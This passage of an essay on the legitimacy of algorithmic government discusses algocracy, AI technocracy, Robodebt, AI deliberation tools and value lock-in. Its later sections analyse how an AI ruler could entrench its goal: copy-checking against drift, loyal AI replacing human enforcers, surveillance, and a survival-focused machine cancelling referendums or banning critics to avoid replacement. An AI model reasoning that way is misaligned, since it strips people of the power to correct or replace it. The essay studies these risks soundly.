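*Accountability* is a decision-maker's duty to give reasons, answer challenges and face consequences. It is closely tied to *legitimacy*, the right to issue binding rules. Being able to force people to comply does not create that right, since a robber with a gun can do the same. Nor does a bad decision remove it, so an elected council can have the right to set a water cap even if the cap is foolish.

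### The threat of algocracy

The best-known argument that algorithms can weaken legitimacy, even when they decide well, comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He isn't describing a machine that seizes power. He expects governments to adopt algorithms one at a time, for good reasons such as speed and accuracy, until nobody can follow how the whole system reaches its decisions. His argument is short:

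1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. The first premise is that results alone are not enough. If they were, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. He also thinks procedure alone is not enough, because a respectful procedure can still lead to terrible decisions.

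People who favour a survival objective judge almost entirely by results. Ross Mittiga gives them some support in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). He argues that a government's legitimacy depends first on keeping its people safe, so authoritarian measures could be legitimate if an emergency left no other way to protect them. But his argument applies only when there is no alternative, and the studies of democracy and emissions give little reason to believe this is so.

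Danaher modelled his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about *epistocracy*, rule by those who know most. If legitimacy depended only on results, and some group was best at achieving them, that group should rule. Estlund replies that a government also owes people reasons they can understand and accept, and that experts may be unable to give such reasons. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely to provide them.

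He sets a fairly high standard for understanding. Suppose a tax office uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit. Citizens must be able to examine the factors it uses and argue about them. They don't need to read every line of code, but they need to know more than that the system finds likely tax evaders. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, similarly argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power legitimately.

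Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon warehouses, which store goods wherever there is shelf space, so books might sit beside kettles. The workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that citizens will end up in the same position with their government. Engineers could build systems that are easier to understand, but companies keep their code secret, machine-learning systems form their own rules, and each new algorithm interacts with many older ones.

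### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher doubts that blocking or dismantling these systems would be practical, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people rely on it. He also doubts that it would be right. An algorithm that detects tax evasion brings in money for schools and hospitals, and one that manages an electricity grid helps it use more wind and solar power. Some systems might be fairer than officials, who can be biased without knowing it, though the designers of these systems can build in the same biases.

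The other response is to keep the algorithms and find ways for people to stay involved. Danaher considers four.

Human review is the most obvious safeguard. European law has given people some protection against fully automated decisions since 1995, with exceptions. But a reviewer can't check reasoning that no human can follow. If only specialists can follow it, citizens and judges will have to trust them, and the threat of rule by algorithm (algocracy) becomes a threat of rule by experts (epistocracy).

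People might instead improve their own minds with drugs or implants. Danaher suggested something like this in 2013, but he now thinks modest improvements wouldn't help anyone follow a system that combines billions of pieces of data. Another proposal is for citizens to record officials as closely as officials watch them. That would give people evidence about what happened to them, but it wouldn't show why the algorithm decided as it did.

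Lastly, everyone could have a personal AI to explain the government's AI. This was speculative in 2016, but today anyone can ask a chatbot to explain an official letter. The user still depends on the company that made the chatbot, and a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the decision. Danaher notes that in chess teams of one human and one computer, strong players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. If that holds in politics, people in such partnerships would learn to defer to the computer. He also considers merging human minds with the machines, but thinks this is speculative and wonders whether individual citizens would survive it.

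Danaher ends by favouring a combination in which the law allows only systems that the ablest humans can understand, while enhancement, such as brain implants, spreads that ability to everyone else. The legal limit seems much more useful than the enhancement. Patients can't check a surgeon's reasoning either, but they can get an independent second opinion. Danaher replies that existing deference to experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that large datasets widen the gap between those who control them and everyone else. That is a reason for governments to pay for independent experts, which they can do before enhancement is available.

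### Whether opacity is the real problem

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) finds Danaher's argument too simple. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. A minister who won't explain a water cap wrongs the farmers because she has a duty to justify it and they have a right to challenge it. An algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human rulers apply to it with less force, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a new argument.

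Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the opposite view. He treats opacity as a defect in itself, however accurate the system is, because people can't come to believe that a system has rightful authority if they can't see how it reasons and have no credible substitute for seeing it. But this argument is about what people can believe, and a very persuasive machine could convince them that it has rightful authority when it doesn't. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without using political philosophers' theories of it.

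Volkov's point has an answer as long as people remain in charge of the algorithm. The minister who installed it still owes the farmers an explanation, and "I don't know how it works" is a poor one. The answer is weaker under full machine rule. If the people who installed the system died 80 years ago and nobody can switch it off, no living person has failed in a duty by leaving the cap unexplained. It seems odd that this would make the rule more legitimate. A more natural conclusion is that the farmers have a right to be governed by someone who can owe them reasons, which is close to the new argument Volkov asks for.

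### A defence of AI technocracy

Sætra builds his "shallow defence" on a thought experiment. A society finds a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, the policies beat those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error or any way to understand how the box works. His argument for using it has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
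2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain complex areas.

Sætra doesn't claim that the third premise is true yet. He assumes it to see whether the political objections would still succeed.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need politics to live well | Few people make policy now, and everyone could still debate society's goals |
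| A government needs people's participation to be legitimate | Citizens can set the goals and help design the algorithms |
| Machines shouldn't make decisions that affect human wellbeing | This would rule out even brake assistance in cars, and what matters is that somebody is responsible |
| Nobody can understand the decisions | People can judge the results, as politicians do when they rely on economists |
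| Nobody is responsible for the decisions | The law can hold the system's makers or a human council responsible |

His conditions are demanding. People must keep democratic control of society's fundamental values and direction, with backup systems and ways to intervene or reduce the use of AI. Somebody must be responsible for what the AI does. He also wants close supervision of any real system because its makers, unlike those of a mysterious box, will usually be companies trying to make a profit. The defence is shallow partly because he sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom.

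Sætra's reply about understanding is least convincing when the goal is survival. Voters can judge a new tax system without following the economics because some of its effects show within a few years, but nobody can judge a policy meant to prevent human extinction that way. The box was given authority because of tests that could not be run on a machine whose objective is humanity's survival.

A council that doesn't understand an algorithm's policy can punish someone after the policy fails, but may not know how to correct it. People can sue the maker of a faulty car, but a national policy that ruins a harvest could cost more than the company that built the algorithm is worth.

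### Citizens choose the goal and the machine chooses the means

Many people would accept Sætra's division of labour as a sensible compromise. Suppose the citizens of a low-lying coastal region vote for the goal "keep the region habitable" and leave the rest to an AI system, which finds three plans. The figures are invented.

| Plan | People who must move | Risk that the region is uninhabitable by 2060 | Same risk by 2150 |
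|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all the sea walls | 0 | 2% | 60% |
| Protect the city and give up the farmland | 40,000 | 1% | 20% |
| Move everyone to higher ground within the region | 500,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

If the system plans only to 2060 and accepts a 2% risk, it can raise the walls and let everybody stay. Planning to 2150 would rule that out, because the risk over that period is 60%, which is far too high by almost any standard. But the citizens never chose the date, and a 70-year-old and a 7-year-old could reasonably disagree about it.

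They didn't choose an acceptable risk either. With 2150 as the date, a 20% limit means giving up the farmland, while a 5% limit means moving half a million people. As with the weight in the water-cap formula, engineers can't work out the right limit from the data.

The system also needs a rule for whose losses count, and how much. Giving up the farmland puts the whole burden on 40,000 people. If the formula measures losses by the market value of property, cheap farmland will look like the right thing to sacrifice. If it gives extra weight to people who can't easily find other work, the farmers might keep their land. The formula could also include or leave out the neighbours whose coast will flood more because of the new walls, and the birds in the marshes.

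Citizens could vote on all this, and they should decide the largest questions. But each vote takes a decision away from the machine, and new questions keep coming up, such as whether to compensate the farmers and how much to pay them. Once people have settled everything that involves values, the machine is an adviser that does calculations for them.

Democracies already separate the choice of goals from the choice of means. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Most people accept this arrangement, although higher rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages. Inflation figures come out every month, so a failure soon shows. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write a public letter explaining why. Members of parliament can question the governor, and parliament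 can change the law. The arrangement works reasonably well under those conditions, but a failure to protect humanity's long-term survival would be hard to detect so quickly. A separate danger is that people might not be able to change the goal later.

### Climate policy

Governments already use computer models to help decide which places to defend from climate change and which to abandon. Critics have accused some of these models of treating flood risk unequally along lines of race and poverty. In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) expect AI to build on the models governments already use, and they foresee three problems for democracy.

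AI may narrow the choice of policies before anyone debates it. Because it needs machine-readable data, it might recommend the farming methods with the best yields and lowest emissions while ignoring what families have learned about their land over generations. The weight it gives each factor is a political choice that few people see. A system trained on past data also tends to favour existing arrangements.

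Governing by algorithm may reduce the number of people who can contribute to policy. Machen and Pearce have observed that policy work has come to favour modellers and statisticians over specialists such as field ecologists, and they expect AI to push this further. AI would also give more influence to the companies that own the systems, most of them in the United States and China. Letting people question a chatbot about climate science doesn't give them a say in policy.

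The third problem is that when a decision goes wrong, nobody may have to answer for it, because responsibility is divided among so many developers, officials and machines. Satellites and AI can reveal illegal logging, but that helps only if a government acts on the information, and the same surveillance has been used against indigenous communities. One project forecasts conflicts over water up to 12 months ahead. Such forecasts direct attention to where violence might break out and away from whoever caused the shortage.

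They compare this with a formal state of emergency, in which a leader takes extra powers that are supposed to be temporary, and people at least know who has them. People could blame Indira Gandhi for India's Emergency, for example, and it ended at an election. AI could spread a kind of emergency rule through everyday administration, with no leader to blame and no end date.

Machen and Pearce don't reject AI. They propose four principles for a limited use of it:

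1. Build applications for specific fields, and treat their results as one source of knowledge among many.
2. Bring the results into debates among experts and the public, and accept that people will legitimately disagree.
3. Let people deliberate about the values built into a system, as well as about its output.
4. Value knowledge that is hard to turn into numbers.

Their article anticipates problems more than it measures them, and it says less about what to do when debate takes too long. A farmer's knowledge of the land may also be out of date if the climate is changing quickly. But the principles would have helped in the coastal example, where the three choices hidden in the formula were the ones that most needed debate.

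*Climate Change and the Political Pathways of AI* (Coeckelbergh and Sætra, 2023) describes a dilemma between technocracy and democracy. On one pathway, the urgency of climate change leads governments to hand more power to AI and the experts behind it. On the other, societies use AI to help people understand the problem and act on it together. Coeckelbergh had previously warned against a green Leviathan, while Sætra had defended a technocracy of AI. The pathways are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The same flood model can help a minister shut down debate or help a town meeting debate its options, and the main difference is whether the participants can change the model's assumptions.

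### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency automated the recovery of benefits it thought it had overpaid, and nobody took responsibility for checking the decisions. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared people's benefit claims with their tax records. Claimants had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the system spread those totals evenly across the fortnights.

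In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system averages the A$13,000 on her tax record across the whole year, giving A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

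Under the old process, staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money, often with payslips from years earlier, and the agency sent debt collectors after some of them. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

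A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. Tribunal members ruled against it from 2017, but their decisions were unpublished and settled only individual cases, so officials carried on.

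Robodebt didn't use machine learning, and its error was easy to understand. This counts a little against Danaher's focus on opacity, since the scheme ran for years even though the public could understand its method. The greater problem was that the burden of proof fell on people with little money or time, while those who could stop the scheme ignored the warnings. A more complicated algorithm would also have made the error harder to find.

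Australia eventually held people to account. In 2024 the country's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had together breached the code of conduct 97 times. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of an earlier settlement. All this required courts, journalists, an opposition that won an election, and named officials who could be made to give evidence.

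*Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) includes a chapter on a smaller case of the same pattern in Gothenburg, Sweden, where a miscoded algorithm assigned children to schools in 2020. It measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city, so some children got places at schools that were close on the map but a long journey away. When a parent sued, the court required her to prove that the system was unlawful, and she lost.

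### A virtual minister and an AI adviser to the cabinet

Albania's AI system Diella shows that a minister's title doesn't make a machine accountable, since a machine can't resign or go to prison. The prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public contracts free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. Legally, a human was therefore in charge from the start, which is reassuring but leaves the title with little meaning.

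The people behind the system still mattered. In December 2025, anti-corruption investigators had the head of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella, which had made none. The project is still in development, so it provides no evidence yet on whether such a system can reduce corruption.

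The United Arab Emirates has done more, with less showmanship. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that uses AI to link laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest changes to the laws. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later it announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The plan to hand half of government services to AI followed in 2026.

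Officially, the lawmaking system advises and drafts, and people make the laws. But the Emirates' national council can't block a law, and the rulers appoint half of its members, so officials who accept bad drafts have little to fear from voters. Making laws faster can cut wasted time, but it can also leave less time for people to object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials who raise objections and judges who block orders protect a country from hasty or tyrannical uses of power, even when an elected government gave the orders. India's sterilisation drive depended on thousands of teachers and police officers, any of whom could refuse or do the job badly, and an automated civil service would remove most of those chances.

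### Whether people would accept it

Survey results vary widely depending on the question. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. The question proposed cutting the number of politicians, so some people may have supported the idea because of a low opinion of politicians rather than a high opinion of algorithms.

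In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 60% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, while around three quarters accepted at least a small role for it in forecasting the weather.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment in 2020 that comes closer to the choice a government would face. They asked 572 people in Germany to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated joint decisions about as highly as decisions by politicians alone on both process and results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

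Political circumstances also affect the answers. In a survey of 703 Israelis during the crisis over their government's planned court reforms, people on the left, who mostly opposed that government, were more favourable to AI in government than people on the right. This might reverse under a left-wing government, and support that depends on who is in office is a weak basis for a permanent arrangement.

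These surveys record opinions at one point in time about systems that hardly anyone has lived under, and attitudes to AI may be changing quickly. Acceptance also isn't the same as legitimacy, since most people might accept a ruler who treats a minority unjustly or reject a fair one.

### Reasons, appeals and responsible officials

Experience so far suggests that people need reasons for a decision, a way to overturn it, and somebody with the power to fix the system, rather than just an assurance that a human is involved.

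Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), asks what sort of reasons would help. Many computer scientists favour *counterfactual explanations*, which tell a person what would have changed the result. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have received a permit if her bank balance had been higher. The explanation is useful to her, but she still doesn't know whether the rule is fair, and the state gains influence over how she lives. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what to change if they want to keep their child. They would have to follow the advice even if it made no sense to them.

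Pamuk thinks that publishing the technical details, the usual alternative, mainly gives power to specialists, many of whom work for private companies. She proposes a *system-level justification*, in which the government explains in ordinary language why it uses the system, how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and why that distribution is fair by standards people have settled politically.

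Britain's 2020 exam results show the difference between a counterfactual explanation and a system-level justification. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid-19, and an algorithm adjusted teachers' predicted grades based partly on each school's past results. It lowered about 39% of A-level grades in England. A counterfactual explanation might have told a student that she would have got an A if earlier pupils at her school had done better, which would have been true but useless to her. To give a system-level justification, the government would have had to defend holding back strong students at weak schools to keep grades in line with previous years. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm within days. The protests succeeded because the unfairness was easy to see and a minister could reverse the decision.

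An appeal needs evidence of how the decision was made. *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how governments buy AI, points out that judges expect a public body to have a record of its decision and reasons for it. When a company runs the system, that evidence may belong to the company, while the public body remains formally responsible. Courts can refuse to accept this. A court in The Hague held that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its workings weren't transparent enough. Robodebt shows that a successful appeal must also help other people. If a tribunal finds a flaw in a method, the agency should have to stop using the method or challenge the ruling in a higher court.

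Naming a responsible official is easy, and British financial regulators already require banks to name a senior manager for each important area. But the official could become a scapegoat, or what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk who has two minutes to approve each recommendation can't fairly take the blame for a bad one. The responsible person should be senior enough to switch the system off and have the time and staff to find out when that is necessary.

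Appeals and official responsibility are incompatible with full machine rule. An appeal means little if no human can overrule the machine, and an official who can't switch it off is responsible in name only. This fits the rule in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) that algorithms should assist the people who make political decisions, not replace them.

### AI as an aid to deliberation

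AI can also help people make decisions together. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate laws come from free and reasoned discussion.

Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had several steps:

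1. Each person privately wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick one.
4. The participants criticised the leading statement.
5. The system revised it in response, and the participants chose the version they preferred.

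More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so this is a weaker test than it may sound. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms and didn't simply repeat the majority's view. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

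The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief can agree on a statement that contains it. Participants also never speak to each other. Habermas wanted people to change their minds because they heard a better argument, while this system searches for wording that people will endorse. Endorsement is a proxy for agreement, and a vague statement can score well on it. "The region should protect its coast fairly" might please both the city and the farmers only because it doesn't say which sea walls to raise.

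Later projects have involved more people and real decisions. In early 2025, almost 8,000 residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding county in Kentucky proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, and Google's AI tools helped sort and summarise thousands of the ideas. Over half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them, but it was easier for people to agree that they wanted more restaurants than it would be to agree on whose land to flood.

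Researchers are also testing AI in other parts of the process. In the 2026 handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, Veri and colleagues examine whether language models can hold a consistent position and weigh trade-offs as human deliberators do. De Liddo and colleagues want AI to keep track of arguments and unresolved disagreements so that later meetings can return to them. Sharoff suggests using AI to help people who aren't used to political debate turn their experience into arguments, though he warns it may introduce bias or false information.

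For the coastal region, a tool like this could record that the farmers accepted the need to move but rejected the price, and show the city what a higher price would cost. The citizens would still have to vote on it, and the council would have to answer to the farmers for the result.

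## How a survival objective could become permanent

People can demand reasons, appeal or vote a minister out only while somebody has the power to change the rules. China's leaders kept the power to change their one-child limit throughout its 35 years, and eventually ended it. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs for so long and so securely that nobody can revise it. A ruler with a survival objective might create that state on purpose by protecting its goal from change. Society might also drift into it as people lose the means or the wish to object.

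### Ordinary stability and lock-in

Many arrangements last for a long time without being locked in. Swedes drove on the left for more than 200 years, partly because changing sides would have been inconvenient, and then switched overnight in 1967. The US constitution is very hard to amend because three quarters of the states have to agree, but Americans used one amendment to ban alcohol in 1919 and another to lift the ban in 1933. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as dictator from 1939 until his death in 1975, and three years later Spaniards approved a democratic constitution.

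*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. It defines *global value lock-in* as happening at a particular time if, before then, many different values might come to guide whoever holds power, but afterwards any powerful actor is very unlikely to adopt values from outside a much smaller set. The definition doesn't require change to be impossible, because a ruler might be able to change its goals but never want to.

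On this definition, stability and lock-in differ in degree. Suppose a regime faces the same chance of overthrow, *p*, every year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*).

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half-life (years) | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
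| 1% | 69 | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.001% | 69,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001% | 6.9 million | 99.99% | 90% |

A regime with a 1% risk of falling each year has a half-life of about 69 years, roughly a human lifetime. If the yearly risk is 0.001%, the half-life is about 69,000 years, more than ten times as long as people have had writing. Even that regime would almost certainly fall within a million years.

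### Storing the goal and staffing the state

Finnveden and colleagues assume somebody has built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They describe how AGI could remove the usual reasons regimes fall.

One reason an institution's goals change is that later generations forget or reinterpret what the founders wanted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by new technology. But founders could spend months explaining a goal to an AI system, work through thousands of difficult cases with it, and store a copy to answer future questions. Digital copies needn't decay, because a computer can compare several and keep whatever most of them contain. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, the chance that the majority is wrong there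 is about one in 3,400. With five copies, it is about one in 100,000. If the institution spread its copies around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

A perfect record isn't enough to keep the objective fixed, because the ruling system has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goal. To catch such changes, the institution could check copies of the system against one another. Suppose that after 300 years, the machine that sets a region's water cap concludes that survival requires closing every farm. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which hasn't had time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. It could then start ten more, give them the evidence in different orders and have them debate. If they disagree with the working machine, the institution resets it. In Forethought's *Persistent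 Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that tended to lower its systems' confidence in the goal. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological development so that it never had to judge anything new.

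This procedure is good at catching random drift, but it also preserves the founders' mistakes. If they forgot to count groundwater, all 11 copies will give the aquifer no weight.

Regimes also fall because their own supporters turn on them, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler whose army, police and power stations all ran on loyal AI systems wouldn't need human supporters, and could use AI to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard watching each person on Earth around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. They expect the price to fall a great deal and think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

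Death removes rulers too, though perhaps less often than people assume. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators usually lose power for other reasons before they die of old age, including defeat by foreign armies, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years.

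The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* is that an institution with no outside rival could pursue its goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

### What could still break it

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. Somebody would first have to learn how to make AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal. They expect this to be easier for a dominant ruler than for a company racing its competitors, because the ruler could use slow, expensive methods and systems no smarter than a person. If nobody manages it, they think misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, rather than ordinary politics returning.

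They are most confident that rulers could store their goals and defeat rebels. They are less sure that the goals wouldn't drift, because they can't identify every possible cause of drift. For instance, rulers that think hard enough about ethics might all arrive at similar values, in which case only those that refused to think about ethics could keep their original ones. A cyberattack that would do limited damage in a divided world might also do more damage in a world with one central power.

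Over billions of years, the regime could meet an alien civilisation at least as strong as itself, suffer a physical event that nobody has predicted, or run out of usable energy. It would also have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. None of this would help people who wanted to change the goal next century.

The case for million-year stability relies on reasoning about machines that don't exist, and nobody has tested the checking procedure for even a decade. But a regime could do terrible harm in far less than a million years. Reducing the yearly risk of overthrow from 1% to 0.1% would keep most people from outliving it, and that seems much easier to achieve than million-year stability.

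### Why a survival objective would protect itself

Most goals give a machine some reason to resist changes to them, since a machine with a new goal would stop pursuing the old one. Suppose a machine ruler estimates that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the next thousand years under its rule, and a 90% chance under a successor that also valued freedom (both figures are invented). Allowing a referendum with a one-in-five chance of replacing it would lower the overall chance of survival to 94%. The ruler might accept that loss if it gave freedom some weight. But if it gave survival lexical priority, meaning that no other benefit could justify any reduction in the chance of survival, it would cancel the referendum even if the loss were a millionth of a percentage point.

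This ruler could allow some criticism. It would have good reason to listen to criticism of its methods, because an engineer who reports a crack in a dam improves the odds of survival. Criticism of the goal itself wouldn't improve those odds and might persuade people to sabotage the system. The ruler could therefore welcome complaints about dams while banning a party that campaigned for people's right to take more risks.

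An algorithm governing for humanity's long-term survival would also have reason to refuse political experiments. If an island asked to govern itself without the algorithm, the rest of the world might learn something from the result, but somebody there could build a forbidden weapon. That risk would always be a reason to refuse for anyone who accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention could let a few people destroy civilisation.

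A government could become permanent even if its hold on power was insecure at first. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the yearly chance of overthrow starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The regime then has about an 82% chance of never falling, whereas one whose risk stayed at 1% would be certain to fall eventually. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule, and an emergency government could pass it without having planned to stay.

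### Institutions that stop needing people

Lock-in may happen without a ruler planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control through many separate decisions to use AI that each seemed sensible at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons. A less visible one is that states and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. They compare such a state to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil money and can more easily ignore their people.

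Competition drives the process, because a company that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments come under similar pressure from rival states. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it. Culture could change too. Ideas have always depended on human followers to survive, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. An idea that spread among AI systems could survive while doing people far more harm.

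Elections might continue through all this, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant, while oversight boards tried to supervise a network too complicated to understand. Some remedies would replace one problem with another. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, it would gain economic power over them just as it came to need them less.

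This is an argument about incentives, and rentier states are imperfect evidence for it. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries have a lot of political influence although they no longer work. These cases suggest that people can keep power after they stop being economically useful, at least for a while, if the institutions are already in place. They don't show what happens when the police and the army no longer need people either. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track the change, for example by measuring AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions, but they say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

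A survival objective could become permanent even if its designers meant it to be temporary. If a machine set every water cap in a region for 60 years, the region might have no hydrologists left who could set one. Voters who disliked the machine's priorities could still vote against it, but they would have nobody to replace it.

### Opinions that come back as advice

People might also keep the power to change the objective but stop wanting to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could happen. A woman tells a chatbot her opinion, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. The new version repeats her opinion to her as if it came from an independent source, and she becomes more confident without having learned anything.

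In their mathematical model, a group of *N* consists of one AI system and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes imprecise measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, the model multiplies its influence by:

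(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

If the product is below 1, recycled evidence fades and everybody eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, recycled evidence grows faster than new measurements arrive, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. After 50 round trips, an early measurement keeps about 0.5% of its influence if the product is 0.9, but has 117 times its original influence if the product is 1.1.

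The threshold is low, but the group might still settle very close to the truth, because any answer other than the exact truth counts as wrong here. Qiu and colleagues also assume that nobody notices the double counting. They add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, which lowers the product, and that fact-checking can pull beliefs back towards the truth.

They then ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents held opinions taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an AI authority, which they believed was an expert but which took its views from them. On all four subjects, the agents ended up clustered near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one subject, their average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. However, the researchers had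 told the agents how much to trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with versions of ChatGPT on one website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas were when people wrote about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models, and the trend turned downwards each time, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

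They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right. What people type into a chatbot may not be what they believe, and a modest loss of variety is far from lock-in. But the mechanism would be stronger under a machine ruler that everybody had to consult. It could explain each restriction as necessary for survival, and when it asked people years later what they valued most, they might say survival.

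### The case for making some values permanent

Few people would want every generation to decide afresh whether to allow slavery. The case for a permanent rule is even clearer for weapons that could end the world, since one wrong decision might leave no one to correct it. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be needed to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values open to change can look reckless, because a fascist government might later take over, but fascists could use the same argument to protect their own values from democracy.

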